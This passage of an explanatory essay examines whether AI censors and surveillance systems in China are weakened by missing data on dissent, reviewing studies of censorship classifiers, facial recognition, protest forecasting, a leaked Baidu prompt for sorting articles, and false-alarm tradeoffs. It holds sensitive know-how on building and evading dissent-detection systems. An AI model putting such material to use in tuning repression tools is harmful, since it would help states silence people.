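The effect on training data also depends on why a post is missing. A platform that deletes a post can keep a copy and train its censor on it as an example of forbidden speech, which it can't do with a post that was never written. The company whose model Yang used built a working censor in a heavily censored country, perhaps in this way. In a 2023 abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, Yang says that accuracy falls with "more pre-existing censorship and repression", but for a platform with good records this should hold only to the extent that censorship makes people stop writing or disguise what they mean.

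*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed Chinese social media users and found that 90.4 per cent of 523 respondents censored themselves at least to some degree. Some said they did it to get past the censors, which may mean they reworded posts instead of dropping them. The platform still stores a reworded post, though a machine may not understand it. The survey therefore cannot show how much useful text disappears.

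The same caution must have affected Yang's starting data. Even if platforms were not yet censoring posts about the pandemic, their users had lived with censorship for years, and the authorities in Wuhan had punished the doctor who first reported the outbreak. The most dangerous kinds of post were probably scarce before Yang removed anything, so they would be scarce in the simulated crisis as well. A real crisis could therefore be harder for the classifier than the simulated one.

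The labels used to test the classifiers have a similar flaw, because they come from the company's model. If that model does not recognise a new euphemism, it scores the post as harmless, and a classifier that makes the same mistake is marked correct. The experiment can measure how far a classifier falls short of an existing censor, but not how much dissent both miss.

Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a "notable gap" between its decisions and those of a human-led process. They concluded that the system was most useful for profiling users and sorting information at scale. It is unknown whether Yang's model came from the same company, but the gap is a reason not to assume that any such model accurately reflects what the state wants removed.

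Researchers could instead use the censors' actual decisions as labels. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) trained classifiers on Weibo posts marked as censored or not, and got the best results from BERT, a language model already trained on general text. Repeating Yang's experiment with these labels would remove its dependence on one company's model.

### What real censors do when the machine fails

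The classifier in Yang's simulated crisis relies only on its old training, but real platforms can respond within hours. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law writes that discussion of "150 years old" rose on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and one user reported that a private WeChat message joking about immortality never reached the intended colleague. The initial rise is what one would expect from Yang's argument when a subject is new to automated censors. The quick suppression shows that this advantage to users can be brief, since a person can add a phrase to a blocklist without any training data.

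Human censors have been part of the system from the start. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* quotes an internet company founder who in 1996 described cutting people off when discussions became too political. According to Law, machines now make a first pass and people decide the ambiguous cases. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes a growing market for this poorly paid, labour-intensive work. The growth is consistent with weak automated censors, but stricter rules or more posts could also explain it.

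In a crisis, automated censors may miss more posts than human reviewers can handle. In the invented example, suppose that users write 1,000 critical posts on a calm day and 10,000 on a crisis day. The classifier misses 200 on the calm day and 5,500 on the crisis day, so reviewers face 27.5 times as many missed posts when speed matters most. With the foreign data, it still misses 4,000 on the crisis day. A platform staffed for ordinary days would be overwhelmed, at least until engineers retrained the classifier on the new posts.

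Censors can also lower the score at which the program deletes a post, which catches more dissent but also deletes more harmless posts. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers face this tradeoff with every predictive system, because a low threshold angers people who did nothing wrong and a high one lets real threats through. It predicts that regimes will swing between tightening and abrupt loosening, and gives China as its example. The tradeoff would exist even with good training data, because no classifier perfectly separates dissent from harmless posts. Missing data makes it worse, since a censor has to delete more harmless posts to catch the same share of unfamiliar dissent.

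Language models may weaken Yang's argument more than human reviewers do. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models could learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples, because they have already learned so much from other text. A platform that uses one may therefore need far fewer forbidden posts of its own. Roberts told Truex that a government relying on its own AI might still have trouble if that AI "doesn't do politics very well", and recalled DeepSeek refusing or making mistakes when asked to analyse Chinese legal documents. But a company can train a separate version to sort posts without the refusals it builds into a public chatbot. Any model will probably have more trouble with jokes and slogans that refer to the previous day's events. During the protests against China's COVID-19 restrictions, some people held up blank sheets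 of paper, which contained no text for a classifier to analyse.

### Dissent borrowed from abroad

The Twitter result supports Yang and Roberts's claim that data from democracies can help censors. Farrell emphasised the significant improvement over domestic data alone, while Doctorow emphasised the large gap that remained. Both can be right, as in the example, where foreign posts raise recall from 45 to 60 per cent but full information would raise it to 80.

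The gap exists because people abroad do not write as people in China would if they were free. Law points out that the coded language of Weibo and WeChat may look nothing like political discussion on X (formerly Twitter). Hiring foreign workers to write or label sensitive posts has the same problem, because decoding the slang takes deep cultural knowledge. The few mainland users who post on foreign platforms are also an unusual group, so their posts may be a poor guide to how a factory worker or a pensioner would complain.

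Law therefore advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors cannot collect examples of the codes that people use at home. This would protect the codes, but in the crisis that Yang simulates, people stop hiding what they think, and many may stop using codes too. A censor would then need examples of plainly worded criticism, which its training data lacks and Law's advice would help supply.

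## Surveillance, forecasting of unrest and data that repression does not spoil

Censors depend on what people write, but police can also use faces, movements and official records. DNA, Harari's example, is another such source, because fear does not change it. Information loss should therefore limit tools of repression that rely on writing much more than those that rely on these other data.

### Cameras and state records

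The most detailed evidence on surveillance comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. Its co-author David Yang, a Harvard economist, is a different person from Eddie Yang. Cao, Li and Yue's later paper on automated censorship has the same title.

Beraja and colleagues studied whether local police buy facial recognition after unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They used a database of world news to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

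When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Other factors, such as a city's rapid growth, might raise both, so the team also estimated the effect using only unrest that the weather helped to cause. Weather affects whether people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but has little to do with a police force's existing plans to buy software. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the estimate varied with how the method randomly split the data, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24.

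It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they already have trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brings less of it where police already own more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model was:

unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (weather) + c × (weather × AI stock) + controls

"AI stock" is the AI that the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. All the variables are in standard deviations, and the estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average AI stock, an increase of one standard deviation in "weather" raised unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The estimate of c was only weakly significant in this version,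 but it was somewhat larger and more statistically significant with the full set of controls.

Where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the drop appears simply because prefectures with modern, competent governments have less unrest.

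In MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja said the results suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". The underlying paper cautions that China's political stability does not come primarily from AI. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded increasing public dissent even as surveillance has deepened. The two findings are compatible because, as Carrozza and colleagues accept, unrest might have grown faster without the cameras.

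Facial recognition suffers little from information loss because it learns to match pictures of the same person. Identity photographs and camera footage accumulate even when people are too frightened to post criticism. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

In the interview with Roberts and the Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan, Truex wondered whether facial recognition might have a blind spot too, because China has so few open dissidents to learn from. That depends on the task. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian distinguish confirming the identity of a known suspect from picking out "risky" strangers among millions of people. Confirming an identity requires only a photograph of the suspect, while picking out strangers requires examples of how people behave before they protest,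 which fear makes scarce. Beraja and colleagues' results do not show which task accounts for the drop in unrest.

People can also hide their faces. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. Pan told Truex that during a recent visit to China, most women on the street wore sun masks that hid nearly everything but the eyes and mouth, probably out of vanity, but that the masks still defeat cameras.

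State records have a different weakness, because they depend on what officials report. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the health codes of customers of failing rural banks red to keep them from travelling to protest. A red code was meant for people who might have COVID-19, so anyone who later used those records to study infections would have been misled. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials underreport incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance.

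### Criticism that censors leave standing

Information loss would also matter less if the state tolerated some criticism. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that the Chinese state did. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. It collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, and the team analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts. Censors had removed about 13 per cent.

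King and colleagues then found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. For each topic they calculated:

censorship magnitude = (percentage of posts censored during the burst) − (percentage censored at other times)

During bursts of posts about events that might lead to collective action, such as protests or the arrest of a protest organiser, the censorship rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 for other news. Censors were no more likely to remove a post because it harshly criticised leaders, and they removed posts about protests whether the posts attacked the government or supported it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. Censors removed much of that discussion too, though it had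 nothing to do with the state.

The authorities therefore had plenty of criticism to read. They may also have kept the deleted posts, since censors usually removed posts after publication, mostly within 24 hours. But King and colleagues could not observe self-censorship or posts that keyword filters had blocked. They suspected that these missing discussions were relatively few but of the greatest interest to the government. Yang thinks automated censors lack these examples. The data King and colleagues used also come from 2011, and China has tightened its controls since.

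The finding also raises a doubt about *AI-tocracy*. If police forces with more facial recognition are also better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest could fall even if real unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, which is hard to reconcile with what King and colleagues saw on social media. They argue more convincingly that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

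### Forecasting protests

Several studies have used tolerated posts to predict events. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why does China allow freer social media?*, examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They found millions of posts about protests, which helped to predict events, and even more accusing people of corruption, which predicted later charges against specific individuals. The accusations were useful to the state even if some of them prompted the investigations.

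Tolerating such posts can help unrest spread. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same three economists found that social media helped protests and strikes spread between cities from 2009 to 2017, although hardly any posts explicitly helped to organise them. A system that searched only for calls to protest would therefore miss much of the relevant discussion.

A forecaster can also use past unrest instead of posts to predict unrest. In Beraja and colleagues' data, unrest in one quarter was a fairly good sign of unrest in the next, with a coefficient of 0.30. Disputes over wages and land are common in China, so there are many past cases to train a model on.

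Nationwide protests against the leadership are much rarer. Kuran's example of ten people shows why more data may not help predict them. A program given only the public record must make the same forecast whether the others are about to speak out or will stay silent.

Real crises are seldom so sudden. Carrozza and colleagues write that protests against China's COVID-19 lockdowns grew over months in 2022 before the demonstrations with blank sheets of paper in November. In October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The authorities could have seen from these events that anger was rising, though probably not when it would spread to many cities at once. The Weibo posts that Qin and colleagues used for prediction end in 2013, so they don't show how well a forecast would have worked in 2022.

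### Language models as censors

A language model may need so few examples of dissent that a censor can simply describe what to look for.

A leak in 2025 shows someone in China working this way. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a large collection of articles on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. The collection held 133,000 items and took up 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) reports that each article came with the same instruction for a language model to sort it into one of 38 categories for monitoring public opinion. The three most important categories were military matters, social developments and current affairs. The instruction described social developments in a few words, including "social problems" and "emergencies".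 Only one category, the political situation in Taiwan, had a specific example. When China Media Project gave the instruction and an article to Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category.

This is good evidence that written instructions can replace many labelled examples, but sorting articles by subject is much easier than recognising a new form of dissent. The collection contained state news and articles from independent accounts, and stories about officials sentenced for corruption ended up in two categories. China Media Project could not establish who had made the collection or exactly why.

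Chinese regulation may also reintroduce information loss into language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a new national standard for generative AI services. Developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. A model that meets this standard has probably been trained on less dissent than a foreign one. A censor could avoid the problem by adapting an openly released foreign model, such as Llama.

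That option is weaker in languages with little text. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot analyse public opinion well in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. Building models that can is not very profitable, so the Chinese state is paying for them. Text from around the world is therefore least useful for monitoring some of the people the state watches most closely.

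In 2013 King and colleagues thought that no known machine-learning method could come close to the accuracy of China's human censors. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the censorship work, but that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement. They examined more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, most often paying 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Employers asked for "political acumen" and good news judgement. The advertisements are indirect evidence of this need, because a company might also keep human reviewers to protect itself from regulators who hold it responsible for mistakes.

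The advertisements also show how companies recover some of the lost information. Reviewers report missed posts, false alarms and new slang, and engineers use these reports to improve the software. Baidu sells a system that feeds reviewers' decisions on satire and coded language back into its training. The system can learn from coded jokes that reviewers catch, but not from jokes that people are too afraid to post.

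The gap Cao and colleagues found between one commercial system and human-led censorship fits Yang's argument, but a shortage of examples is only one possible cause. A company might, for instance, design its system to screen posts first and leave the difficult ones to people.

User profiling, which Cao and colleagues rated more highly, may suffer less from such a shortage. One of Tencent's products gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and increases penalties for repeated violations. The score can draw on patterns of activity that even a cautious user reveals, so it may help censors who misjudge many individual posts.

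### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a system with good data makes mistakes, and these matter more when its target is rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99 per cent accurate, it will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten. But it will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a real threat.

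The table uses invented figures to show what happens when the police raise the threshold for the same million people.

| Threshold | Real threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 7 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| High | 4 of 10 | 100 | 3.8% |

A better system can reduce both kinds of error, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If a system caught nine of the ten threats and flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms and the dilemma would hardly matter. But to become that accurate, it would probably need many examples of people who went on to threaten the regime. There are few such people, and they hide their intentions, so information loss makes the threshold problem harder to solve.

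A regime may also tolerate false alarms. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials accept many of them, even to the point of mass internment, to avoid missing a single real threat. Pan expects a backlash only when enough people suffer, as they did during the lockdowns. Ten thousand false alarms in a million people may provoke little backlash if most of those wrongly flagged belong to a minority. Roberts added that greater accuracy could strengthen surveillance by giving people less reason to object to it.

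Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that surveillance works partly as a bluff, because people who believe they might be watched will censor themselves. If so, a system can reduce dissent even if it is inaccurate. Beraja and colleagues found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which is some evidence against this, since people on the street can see a camera but not the software behind it. A successful bluff would also worsen information loss, because people who fear the system more will say less.

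### Roberts on the balance of power

Roberts told Truex in 2026 that AI could strengthen both governments and their opponents, as the printing press and social media did. Surveillance used to require many people, whom the state had to recruit and supervise and who might have their own aims. Machines make the state less dependent on them. Roberts also thinks control is easier when most people get their answers from a few models, as they once got their news from a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT and regulate the domestic models that most people then use. Pan pointed out that Chinese companies publish many of their models, so people can alter them to remove some political restrictions. Most users lack the skills and equipment to do this.

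Roberts expects people to learn what the state is watching for and avoid it, which gives the state a reason to watch more closely. AI might also do some of the work of independent organisations the Chinese government has suppressed. For example, it could search thousands of official documents for evidence against a local government without anyone holding a meeting. Such work can be done without public posts that a censor could learn from, although the company that runs the model might see it.

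Roberts also raised Yang's argument that automated censors are weakest in a crisis. Cameras do not have that weakness, but identifying protesters may not be enough once there are too many to arrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Iran, which had installed AI-driven street cameras to enforce its dress code for women. In January 2026, millions protested across all 31 provinces despite the cameras, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias.
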